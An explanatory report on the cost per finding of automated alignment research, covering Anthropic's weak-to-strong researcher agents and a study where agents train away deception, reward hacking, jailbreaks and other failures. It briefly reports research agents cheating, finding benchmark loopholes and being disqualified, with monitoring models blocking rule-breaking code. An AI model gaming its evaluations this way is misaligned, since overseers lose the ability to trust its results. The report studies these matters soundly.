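# The compute cost per finding of automated alignment research

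## Automated alignment research and how the cost of a finding is counted

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Much of it consists of experiments in which a researcher picks a fault in a language model, changes the model's training, and measures whether the fault has shrunk. Well-studied faults include deception (making a claim that the model has enough information to recognize as false), sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Another part of the field studies how people could tell whether a future system more capable than its human supervisors was safe.

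In 2026 several research groups published experiments in which AI agents do alignment research with little human help. A research agent is an AI model with tools that proposes experiments, runs them and interprets the results. Some of the groups report what the work cost, in one case a few dollars an hour. The more important figure is the cost per finding, where a finding is a result that is correct, new and useful for a stated purpose. Comparing an agent's hourly cost with a researcher's salary can mislead, because an hour of work may not produce a finding and running the agents can be a minor part of what a finding costs.

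The best-known early statement of the idea is OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The company set a four-year deadline and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), that the next step would be to ask the automated researcher how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The plan relies on compute standing in for experienced alignment researchers, who are scarce. A company can buy compute, so if that works, the amount of alignment research would depend on money. OpenAI did not estimate the cost per result.

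In April 2026, a group including Leike at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a small-scale working version. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues call their agents automated alignment researchers, or AARs, and describe them as a way to turn compute into alignment progress.

### One cycle of work

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a second Anthropic experiment, in which five agents work in parallel on one alignment failure, such as deception. Four other agents first compile a survey of published methods. Each of the five then reads the survey and a leaderboard of everything the group has tried so far, searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods. It writes a short paper, without results, on its top-ranked method, covering the idea, the training objective,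 the data and the settings. A monitoring model reads the agent's code and blocks it if it breaks a rule, such as the ban on training on benchmark data.

If the code passes, the agent trains the target model, a small language model, for about half an hour on one H200 data-centre processor. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the agent posts the score to a shared forum. The cycle then starts again in a fresh session, with a memory file of what the agent has already tried. This continues for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

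The steps draw on different budgets. Reading, proposing and writing use tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge, and the price of those tokens is the inference cost. Training and scoring use processor time, which is the experiment compute. The cycle itself uses little human labour. People chose the fault, picked the benchmarks and wrote the rules before it began, and they will have more to do afterwards if they want to know whether the winning method works.

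Other research agents don't follow such a routine. Wen and colleagues found during development that their agents did worse under a prescribed workflow, because agents left to themselves would often test a doubtful premise with little compute before committing to a full training run. This is sensible research practice, but it makes it unclear what counts as one attempt, so a group that reports a cost per attempt has to define the term.

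### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

This cycle depends on the evaluator, which returns a score each time and so lets the agents run for two days without a person reading their work. Wen and colleagues call tasks that allow this "outcome-gradable." In their own task, a weak model teaches a stronger one, and the result can be scored without following the agent's reasoning. The score, performance gap recovered, is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have done with correct labels.

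Plenty of alignment work has no such number. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute sort research tasks by how well people can judge the output. Crisp tasks have a definite answer that experts agree on, such as whether a proof is valid. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, but some are still easy to judge. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if nobody can write down the rule. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong, which they call hard to supervise. One example is deciding what a good result on an honesty test implies about a model's conduct after release. Another is combining many experiments that all share the same assumptions into one estimate of risk.

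They argue that alignment has an unusual number of these tasks. This is because researchers on AI capabilities can usually measure the thing they want, while alignment researchers have to work with stand-ins. Alignment researchers want to know whether a powerful system would do serious harm if it had the chance, and they cannot give it the chance and watch.

Outcome-gradable tasks also rely on proxies. Anthropic concedes in its summary of the experiment by Chen and colleagues that such evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that some failures are too rare or too recent for any benchmark to exist. The decision that the benchmark was a fair proxy was itself hard to supervise. But on an outcome-gradable task, people make that difficult judgment once, before the agents start, and reuse it for every later attempt, whereas on a hard-to-supervise task they have to judge each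 result afresh. This matters a great deal for the cost of a finding, because the work of judging once is spread over more findings as results accumulate.

### Cost-of-pass

The simplest measure of what a correct result costs comes from work on ordinary language-model questions. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) compares models that differ in both price and accuracy by the expected spending per correct answer, which it calls the cost-of-pass. If an attempt at a problem costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, and attempts are independent, it takes 1/*R* attempts on average to get the first success, so the cost-of-pass is *C*/*R*. A model that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time has a cost-of-pass of $2. One that costs ten cents per attempt and succeeds one time in fifty has a cost-of-pass of $5, and one that never succeeds has an infinite cost-of-pass,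 however low its price.

*Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026), a benchmark for science agents, reports the same kind of figure. It gave agents a limited budget of laboratory measurements in biology, chemistry and materials science, and counted a trial as solved if the agent both found good designs and delivered a model that could rank unseen ones. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 28% of its trials at $1.38 per solved trial, and GPT-6 Astra solved 72% at $14.63. Multiplying these costs by the success rates gives about 39 cents per attempt for Luna and $10.50 for Astra. Luna's cost-of-pass is about a tenth of Astra's, though each success rate is based on only about 18 trials, since the benchmark's 180 trials were spread over ten agents.

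Those figures also leave out the cost of running real experiments. The agents in that benchmark order measurements from a simulated laboratory service, which mostly replays values from published experiments, so their experiments cost almost nothing. In a real laboratory, each wrong guess would have used up samples and instrument time, and an agent that fails in 72% of its trials might no longer look like good value.

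Erol and colleagues found a more basic weakness in their own measure. They told a small model to answer multiple-choice questions at random. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with about $8 for the best model that tried to answer. With four options, a guesser is right a quarter of the time, so if a guess costs almost nothing, a correct guess does too. But nobody would buy these answers, because about three would be wrong for every correct one and the buyer couldn't tell them apart. Cost-of-pass works when a free and reliable grader checks the answers, and the random guesser looks good because the benchmark supplies one.

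Research findings can seldom be checked for free. An agent that produces hundreds of plausible write-ups, only a few of them true, resembles one that guesses, and someone has to pay to sort the true write-ups from the false ones.

### From cost-of-pass to cost per finding

Erol and colleagues leave room for this in their framework. The cost of an attempt can include verification, tool fees and a share of fixed costs, although their own measurements omit them. For research it helps to write the pieces out separately:

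cost per finding = (*F* + *n*(*a* + *qh*)) / (*np*)

*F* is the human cost of preparing the task, *n* is the number of attempts, and *a* is the cost of inference and experiment compute per attempt. A human checks a share *q* of the attempts, at a cost of *h* per check, and *p* is the chance that an attempt yields a true finding. The numerator is the total cost, and the denominator is the expected number of true findings. Without preparation or checks, the formula reduces to *a*/*p*, which is cost-of-pass.

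*F* includes choosing the problem, building or selecting the benchmark, running baselines, and closing off ways an agent could raise its score without solving anything. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to shift to this work from having ideas and trying them. When a benchmark serves several projects, *F* can be split among them, and the accounts should show how.

Other costs in *n* and *a* can be easy to miss. Pilot runs, crashed runs and runs disqualified for cheating all cost money, so they should be counted in *n*. The cost of automatic checks by a monitoring model should be included in *a*. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes the accounting of such costs as a gap in current reporting. An agent that tops a leaderboard by making ten times as many model calls may simply be more expensive, and readers cannot tell if the calls go unreported.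 Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The second half of harness design*, ask for a complete account that covers running the system, human effort, experiments and outside services, and the rework that errors cause. The formula has no separate term for rework. Repeating a botched experiment raises *a*, while a result that later proves wrong does not count as a finding and so lowers *p*.

To see how the parts combine, suppose a team spends $10,000 preparing a task. Its agents make 150 attempts, each using $10 of inference and experiment compute. One attempt in ten looks good enough for a human check, which costs $300, and 2% of all attempts yield a true finding. The table also shows a run ten times as long.

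| Invented example | 150 attempts | 1,500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Inference and experiment compute | $1,500 | $15,000 |
| Human checks | $4,500 | $45,000 |
| Total | $16,000 | $70,000 |
| True findings expected | 3 | 30 |
| Compute per finding | $500 | $500 |
| Full cost per finding | $5,333 | $2,333 |

For the shorter run, a team that counted only compute would report $500 per finding, but the full cost is $5,333, including $3,333 for preparation and $1,500 for checking. If inference and processors were free, the full cost would fall by 9%, to $4,833. Doubling the success rate to 4% would instead halve the full cost from $5,333.

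In the longer run, the preparation cost per finding drops to $333, while the compute and checking costs stay the same. The full cost per finding cannot fall below $2,000, however many attempts the agents make, unless *a*, *q*, *h* or *p* changes. Human checking accounts for three quarters of that minimum. Which cost is largest depends on the task. If each attempt had to train a larger model at a cost of $1,000, the shorter run would cost about $54,800 per finding, nearly all of it for compute.

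Falling model prices are making the human costs of a finding more prominent. Zeng and colleagues report that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. They contrast this with a project to replicate experiments in cancer biology, which spent an average of $52,574 per replicated paper. Rerunning a training script is far cheaper than repeating a laboratory experiment, but a falling token price does not lower the cost of finding out whether a result holds.

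### What the success rate conceals

The hardest term to measure is *p*, the share of attempts that yield a true finding. Prices come from invoices and hours from timesheets, but *p* depends on someone's judgment of which results are true.

In the example, 15 attempts go to a human check and 3 are real, which assumes the automatic score picks out every real finding. If one real finding scores too low to reach a person, the team has two findings for its $16,000, or $8,000 each. Human checkers can also accept false results. If they accept a quarter of the 12 false ones, the team counts six findings and reports a cost of $2,667 each, half the true figure, and its accounts don't show the error.

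On an outcome-gradable task, a benchmark withheld from the agents can catch many such mistakes at low cost. On a hard-to-supervise task, the human checkers share the blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons to expect that agents' errors will be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes no reviewer would think to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals to a model that it is being tested. So *h* rises, and past some point spending more on checks no longer improves accuracy. A low cost per finding on such a task could mean that the agents are efficient or that the checkers are lenient.

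Repetition adds a statistical problem. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents' headline score is the best of roughly 150, and that the maximum of many noisy measurements is too high on average. If 150 methods had no effect and their scores were pure noise, the best score would still be more than two and a half standard deviations above zero. A team therefore has to test the winner again on fresh data before counting it as a finding.

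Luck also affects the cost per finding when there are so few findings. With a 2% success rate, 150 attempts yield three findings on average, but about one such set of attempts in twenty would yield none and still cost $16,000. A published cost per finding based on two or three findings is therefore a rough estimate, even if the spending is known exactly. Erol and colleagues acknowledge that their measure uses only expected values and does not account for risk.

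### Hours, averages and values

Published figures often give a price per agent-hour, but the cost of a finding also depends on how many hours it takes. An agent at $4 an hour that needs 5,000 hours costs $20,000 per finding, while one at $40 an hour that needs 100 hours costs $4,000. The hourly rates are also hard to compare. Wen and colleagues report about $22 per agent-hour and Chen and colleagues about $4, against $150 for a human researcher, but the $22 includes processors and the $4 covers only model use.

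Sources also define an hour differently. The Anthropic figures count the hours an agent runs. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), divides the cost of getting an agent through a task by the time the task takes a person. Using a chart by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Ord estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour, the rate the chart assumes for a human software engineer, on two-hour tasks. On the longest tasks in these estimates, the agent fails half the time, so the buyer also pays for failed attempts.

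Ord's hourly rates are probably too high, because the method divides a spending limit by the length of task an agent completes half the time, and that limit must also cover some much longer tasks. Ord also warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates. These two problems may explain part of the gap between $13 and $120. Still, if the rate varies at all with task length, a single hourly rate cannot describe an agent, and a rate measured on short tasks can't be assumed to hold for long ones.

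Average cost misleads in a different way. In the invented example, the average finding costs $5,333, but once the team has paid for the preparation, the next finding costs only $2,000, since 50 more attempts at $40 each should produce it. The $2,000 figure is relevant to a funder deciding whether to extend the project, but a funder starting a similar project from nothing can expect to pay $12,000, including preparation, if the team stops after its first finding.

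That calculation optimistically holds the success rate fixed. Agents try promising ideas first, and a result that repeats an earlier one is not a new finding. They also read each other's posts, so their attempts are not the independent trials that cost-of-pass assumes. Suppose a second batch of 150 attempts costs another $6,000 and produces only one new finding. The average cost per finding over both batches is $5,500, barely above the first batch's $5,333. The marginal cost has tripled, from $2,000 to $6,000, but someone who tracked only the average would see little change and keep funding the programme.

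Cost-of-pass counts every success equally. Erol and colleagues say it suits work in which each success contributes about the same amount, such as resolving customers' queries. Research findings vary more in value. Of the three findings in the example, two might be small improvements worth $2,000 each to the team, and the third a method worth $50,000. The third would cover the cost of the whole project, while the other two would cost more than they return. Another team could report a lower cost of $1,000 per finding and still lose money on every one if each were worth $500.

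Erol and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no success with a measure of utility and calculating the cost per unit of it. This would solve the problem in principle, but somebody has to assign the utilities, and the estimates would be uncertain for alignment findings, whose value may depend on systems that do not exist yet. A more modest remedy is to state what counts as a finding alongside the dollar figure, which is meaningless without that definition. A team that counts any improvement over the untrained model will report a lower cost than one that counts only methods that also work on a larger model, and both reports can be accurate.

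### Comparing agents with people

The fair way to compare agents with human researchers is by how much each would have to spend to reach the same result. On an outcome-gradable task, the result is a score. The human-relative cost at a fixed score is the human expenditure needed to reach that score divided by the agents' expenditure. A ratio of 4 means that people would need four times as much money as the agents. The comparison doesn't depend on hours worked, and it doesn't require counting the agents' wasted attempts separately, since their expenditure already includes them.

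A cost comparison between agents and human researchers is only as accurate as the two totals. Both totals have to include the compute used for experiments, as well as tokens and wages. Agents can run experiments around the clock, and comparing only token prices with salaries would treat that compute as free.

The cost of preparation is easy to forget because both sides need it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the agents' attempts and checks cost $6,000 and that human researchers would spend $24,000 to reach the same score. The human work then costs four times as much. But if both sides first need a benchmark that costs $10,000 to prepare, the totals are $16,000 and $34,000, and the ratio falls to about 2.1. The first ratio is correct for a team that already has the benchmark, and the second for a team that still has to build it.

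The cost of a human finding should also include failed attempts. For their benchmark questions, Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert nearly always answers correctly, so the expert's cost-of-pass is just the fee. They admit that this assumption may not hold for very hard problems, which include open research questions. Researchers spend months on ideas that fail. Counting only the agents' failures favours the humans in the comparison, by an amount that is difficult to estimate because few people publish their failures.

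A single ratio of human cost to agent cost is rarely enough. Agents may reach a modest score for a tenth of what people would spend and then stall while people keep improving, so that the ratio falls below 1 at a higher score. The budget above which people achieve more per dollar is called the expenditure horizon. If a study reports the ratio at only one score, choosing a different score could have reversed the result.

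A hard-to-supervise task has no score to hold fixed, so someone has to judge that the agents' result and the human result are equally good before their costs can be compared. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get this kind of judgment wrong.

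## The weak-to-strong supervision experiment and its $18,000 bill

The April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues is a convenient first case because it has an automatic score, a human baseline on the same task and a published total for the agents' spending. Nine research agents worked on an open alignment problem for five days. They cost about $18,000 and reached a score of 0.97. Two of the study's authors had reached 0.23 in the week before the agents took over. The cost per finding depends on the work that the $18,000 leaves out, and on whether the agents' methods work beyond the small models and the dataset they used.

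### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers train today's models partly on human judgments of their answers. If models become much more capable than people, some of those judgments will contain mistakes that people can't detect, and developers will want the models to outperform their supervisors instead of copying the mistakes. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small version of this problem that researchers can study now. A weak model stands in for the human supervisors and labels examples, some of them wrongly. A stronger model then learns from those labels. It can outperform the weak model because its earlier training already gave it a good deal of knowledge and the labels serve mainly as a guide to the task, but it can also learn the weak model's errors.

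The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is a ratio:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The ceiling is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. As an invented example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student is right 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

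The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. Both models are openly available. Wen and colleagues chose them because the gap between the two is wide, the teacher still does better than chance, and training the student takes less than two hours. The short training time keeps experiment compute low and is one reason not to expect the same bill for the same research on a large model.

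The researchers built three datasets in which the model chooses between two answers. In the chat dataset, it picks the better of two chatbot replies. In the mathematics dataset, it judges whether a solution is correct, and in the coding dataset, it judges whether a program is correct. Each dataset has one test set that resembles the training data and another that differs from it. For example, the second mathematics test set uses problems from AIME, an American school competition.

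The agents' main search used only the chat data. Wen and colleagues kept the mathematics and coding datasets for checking the results afterwards, because agents had found ways to get the labels right on them without using the weak teacher or the student's own abilities.

### Seven days of human work, then five days of agents

To set the human baseline, two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The simplest trains the strong model on all the weak teacher's labels, and a variant uses only the labels the teacher was confident about. The third elicits answers from the strong model without labels, and the fourth trains the strong model to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge. The best result on the chat data was the PGR of 0.23.

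The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated workspace for writing code and training models, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, so an agent had to send its predictions to a remote server, which returned a PGR. Each agent also received a short, vague starting direction. One example, which Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, the technique that needs no labels.

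Over the next five days, the nine agents logged a total of 800 hours. They would have logged 1,080 if they had run without a break, so the average agent was working about three quarters of the time.

Their methods vary a good deal in complexity. One of the simpler ones, MDL Curriculum, trains the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on the whole set at a lower learning rate. It reached a PGR of 0.68, about three times the two authors' best result, although it is a modest step beyond the confident-labels method they had already tuned. The human score may therefore have been fairly easy to beat for anyone with time to try many variations.

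A more elaborate method scored 0.93. Without using labels, it looks for a pattern in the strong model's internal activity that separates better answers from worse ones. It gives more weight to training examples on which this pattern agrees with the weak teacher, then adjusts the model to give confident answers that stay the same when the two options swap places. It does this for sixteen copies of the strong model and combines their predictions.

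Wen and colleagues don't divide the $18,000 between inference and experiment compute. In a later experiment, Chen and colleagues spent $4 per agent-hour on inference. At that rate, 800 agent-hours would come to $3,200, leaving nearly $15,000 for experiment compute. But those agents used a newer model and followed a different routine, so the true split could be quite different.

### How the human work compares

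Wen and colleagues report the human effort in days but don't put a price on it. If both authors worked seven eight-hour days at $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, their 112 hours would have cost $16,800, close to the agents' $18,000. An agent-hour cost about a seventh as much as a human hour, but the agents worked about seven times as many hours. On these assumptions, the agents saved no money but reached a higher score.

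The human cost would be $25,200 with twelve-hour days, or $8,400 if the authors gave only half their time to the task. The $150 rate comes from another study and may not match what these two people cost their employer. The estimate also leaves out the cost of processors, which the agents' bill includes.

A bigger problem is that the authors tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the code for the authors' baselines. The seven days of human work were therefore an input to the agents' five. A team that started from nothing and followed the same path to 0.97 would pay for both, or $34,800 on the assumptions above. The agents might have done nearly as well without the baseline code, but Wen and colleagues report no such run.

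The two authors did not get a second week. At $150 an hour, $18,000 would buy 120 more hours of their time, or seven and a half days each. They would probably have improved on their PGR of 0.23, but nobody knows by how much. The fairest comparison, human-relative cost at a fixed score, is therefore impossible. The humans never reached the agents' PGR of 0.97, and the agents started from the human result, so they have no separate cost for reaching 0.23.

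The 0.97 is also probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions to the server as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set (data used to choose between methods). Some agents also cheated, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught. The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is probably too large to come from lucky submissions alone, but the last few hundredths mean little.

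### The costs outside the bill

The $18,000 pays for one team of nine agents over 800 hours. It doesn't include the preparation, which Wen and colleagues describe as a substantial effort. They checked that a model could not solve the tasks by remembering its training data. They also balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty in the coding dataset, so that a model couldn't guess the label from how hard the problem looked. Agents still found loopholes, and they found others after the researchers patched the first ones.

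The bill also excludes the many development runs in which the researchers worked out how to run the agents by trying fixed workflows, lists of ideas written in advance, and three ways of sharing findings. The 800 hours also exclude a second team of nine agents, which worked without assigned directions as a comparison.

No published figure exists for the cost of this preparation. If two people had each spent four 40-hour weeks on it, again at $150 an hour, it would have cost $48,000, more than two and a half times the agents' $18,000 bill. Wen and colleagues have released the environment, datasets and baselines, so another team working on the same problem could avoid much of the expense.

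Some later accounts make the human contribution sound smaller than this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes direction-setting as "the only meaningful role a human played", though it also notes that people chose the problem and created the scoring rubric. Clark concludes that AI systems can do research end to end after "a small amount of expert human calibration". Both descriptions fit the five days in which the agents ran, but not the whole project, in which people wrote the baselines, built the tests and decided what the results meant.

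Bowkis and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of an early stage of automation, in which agents optimise a measure and people still have to judge whether the results generalise or merely exploit the measure. That judging also costs money. Wen and colleagues write that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them. This is encouraging for the cost of human checking, but they don't report how many hours it took.

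### Testing the methods on new data

To test whether the agents' findings generalized, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods from the chat data to mathematics and coding. They let themselves retune numerical settings but not add or remove any part of a method.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's announcement of the study, reports that the top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics, almost as high as on chat. On coding it reached 0.47, about half its chat score but double the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics and made the strong model worse on coding. That method depends heavily on the strong model's answers before training, and the model is much worse at judging code than mathematics.

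These tests are better evidence than the 0.97 because the agents had not developed the two methods on the new datasets. They are also better evidence than the second test set within each dataset. When agents worked directly on mathematics and coding, some of their shortcuts also passed that set, because its questions had the same quirks.

Two methods are a small sample, and possibly a favourable one. The technical report calls them representative of the agents' ideas, but Anthropic describes them in its announcement as the two highest-scoring. If the announcement is right, the agents' other methods may transfer less often.

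### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model far more capable than the four-billion-parameter student, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Its best configuration gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. (These are points on that evaluation's own scale, so the result does not correspond to a PGR of 0.5.)

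The sources disagree about which method was tried in production. Anthropic writes that it was the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, well below the record. Their account is more detailed and probably more reliable. If it is correct, nobody has reported a production trial of the method that worked on all three datasets.

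The way EM Posterior works helps to explain the failure. It begins by asking the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, with several prompts and with the replies in both orders. The margin between the probabilities of the two answers shows which way the model leans and how strongly. The method then estimates how often the weak teacher errs on different kinds of example, and combines the two sources by Bayes' rule:

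P(true label | weak label) ∝ P(weak label | true label) × P(true label)

The middle term comes from the teacher's estimated error rates and the last term from the strong model's margins. Where the teacher is unreliable and the strong model's margin is large, the strong model's prediction can overturn the teacher's label. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method repeats the correction twice, using the student's improved predictions.

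On the production data, Wen and colleagues found that the margins were too weak to usefully correct the labels. If the strong model barely favors one reply over the other, the last term is close to one half for both, and the formula mostly returns the teacher's label. The student then learns from nearly the same labels as before, so it is unlikely to improve much.

The researchers suspect that they failed to elicit Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge because they asked it only for a single letter, A or B. Its preferences might have been clearer if they had let it reason before answering or had measured the probability it assigned to each full reply. This is plausible, but they had not tried either approach. More broadly, they conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data on which the agents developed them.

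Chen and colleagues found that agents that optimised a single benchmark did not produce a method that generalized, which supports the broader lesson. The April agents had also searched on a single dataset, but their top method carried over to two new ones, so a narrow search can still produce a method that generalizes. The production trial changed the model, the data and the training system at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

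The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the effect "vanished" in production. That is fair for the one method Anthropic tried there, but the result for the agents' other methods is unknown.

### Three definitions of a finding

The $18,000 works out to very different costs per finding, depending on what counts as a finding. Wen and colleagues describe five methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93, all far above the human 0.23. In the table, all five are assumed to have come from the 800-hour run. The last column adds the illustrative $16,800 for the human baseline. Neither cost column includes preparation or the transfer tests.

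| What counts as a finding | Known findings | Agents' bill only | With human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score far above the human one on chat | At least 5 | $3,600 | $6,960 |
| A method that also works on mathematics | 2 of 2 tested | $9,000 | $17,400 |
| A method that works on mathematics and coding | 1 of 2 tested | $18,000 | $34,800 |
| A method that improves a production model | 0 of 1 tested | None found | None found |

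At least three of the five methods have no reported transfer test. Some of these untested methods might also qualify, so the dollar figures are upper limits for the spending they include.

The right row depends on the purpose. For a team that wants to know how a strong model can outperform a weak teacher, the method that worked on all three datasets is a real candidate for a finding, and $34,800 plus preparation may be a reasonable price. The five high scores on chat are weaker candidates, since nobody needs a four-billion-parameter model that is slightly better at ranking replies. The experiment has not yet produced a finding for a team that wants to improve Claude.

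One failed trial is weak evidence of how often the agents' methods would work in production. Even if half of them worked, a single trial would fail half the time. The PGR also doesn't measure practical requirements such as efficient use of hardware and compatibility with existing systems, which Wen and colleagues mention. A method that needs sixteen copies of a model could be too expensive to use at scale.

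Suppose that one high-scoring method in ten works in production, and that each trial costs $5,000 in staff time and processors. Both numbers are invented. Each usable method would then cost $86,000, with $36,000 for ten methods at $3,600 each and $50,000 for ten trials. Free agents would save $36,000. A free test that identified the good method in advance would save $45,000, because the team could skip nine trials.

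## Agents that train away ten alignment failures

In the weak-to-strong experiment, most of the agents' methods were never tested outside the task that produced them. Anthropic's next experiment, published in August 2026, tested its agents' methods more thoroughly. Chen and colleagues gave teams of agents ten alignment failures, one at a time, then tried the winning methods on benchmarks the agents had never seen, on larger models and in simulated conversations. Inference for one team cost at most $960. The cost of a finding is harder to state, because some of the winning methods look weaker under stricter tests.

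The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version changes the wording slightly but reports the same experiments and results. Both abstracts limit their conclusion to "well-characterized failures", which describes the work more exactly than the title's "reliably". All ten failures already had several public benchmarks, and agents that worked with only one did much worse.

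### A run on deception

In the deception run, for example, the target was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model that can answer a factual question correctly and then contradict itself under pressure, such as when a user offers a tip for a particular answer. Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to raise its scores on three parts of MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A second benchmark, DeceptionBench, was held out in files that only the evaluator could open.

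The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on and how the untrained model scored, but they never saw the test questions. They also couldn't write the training answers themselves or take them from a larger model. Without that rule, an agent could have copied Claude's behaviour into the small model, and a team with no better model to copy from could not have used the result.

The winning method, found after about 160 proposals, trains Gemma on its own answers. It first collects the model's answers to neutral questions, then adds pressure to the same questions and trains the model to answer as before. It also plants a statement in a passage and asks the model to continue the passage. Each passage has a true and a false version that are otherwise identical, so the model has to learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict everything.

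The best human idea for deception used the same core mechanism as the agents' method, training the model to give the same answers under pressure as it gives without pressure. It differed mainly in its refinements, such as focusing on prompts where the model had given in. The agents' lead on deception therefore probably comes more from repeated testing than from a new principle.

### How the score works

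For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method closes:

headroom closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

On one hallucination benchmark, the untrained model scored 0.577. A method that raised this to 0.80 would close 53% of the gap. A method that made the model worse would have a negative value.

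The agents' overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, found by multiplying the three to five values together and taking the corresponding root. It favours methods that help on every benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If a method has no effect on one benchmark, or makes the result there worse, its overall score is zero.

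The overall score can make a large improvement on one benchmark look small. In a side experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The best method closed 37% of the gap on one benchmark but 1.1% on another, and its overall score was 4.5%. Agents free to choose any training method reached 26.4%.

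In the main runs, the best scores ranged from 26% on sycophancy to 96% on reward hacking. For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If a finding is defined as improvement on one held-out benchmark, the study has ten findings.

### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

To compare the agents with humans, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people through Surge AI, a company that supplies expert labour. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year, with an average of 2.5 years, and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. A second expert reviewed every submission. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and trained the target model three times with each one.

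| Alignment failure | Human ideas | Highest human score | Agents' best score | Hours until agents passed the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% | 14.5 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% | 7.4 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% | 3.5 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% | 0.0 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% | 6.7 |

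The human column lists the highest safety score even when the idea behind it failed the check on general capabilities, as the power-seeking idea did.

The hours average 6.4, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 10.9. The figures in the first version show that these are elapsed hours since the team's first idea, so five agents working for 6.4 hours used about 32 agent-hours. The average includes reward hacking and social bias, where every human idea scored zero, so the agents needed only one valid method with a positive score. On the four failures where a human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average, or 43 agent-hours.

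The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test anything. A team of agents that scores 150 methods in 48 hours tests about three an hour, so it would have tried about 27 by the time it passed the best human idea. A method's score drops to zero if it makes one benchmark slightly worse, a mistake the researchers could have caught with one trial run. Chen and colleagues also don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

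They also acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, given their greater incentives, resources and time. However, agents that started from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so the ideas may have been of little use to a team that could already run experiments.

In its public summary, Anthropic makes the gap between agents and humans look wider by comparing the agents' average of 85% on deception with a human average of 20%. The 85% averages only the winning methods from several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas, the best of which reached 68%.

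### What one run cost

Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Their agents cost roughly $4 per agent-hour, but that figure covers only inference, unlike the $22 per agent-hour in the weak-to-strong experiment. A full estimate has to add the cost of processors.

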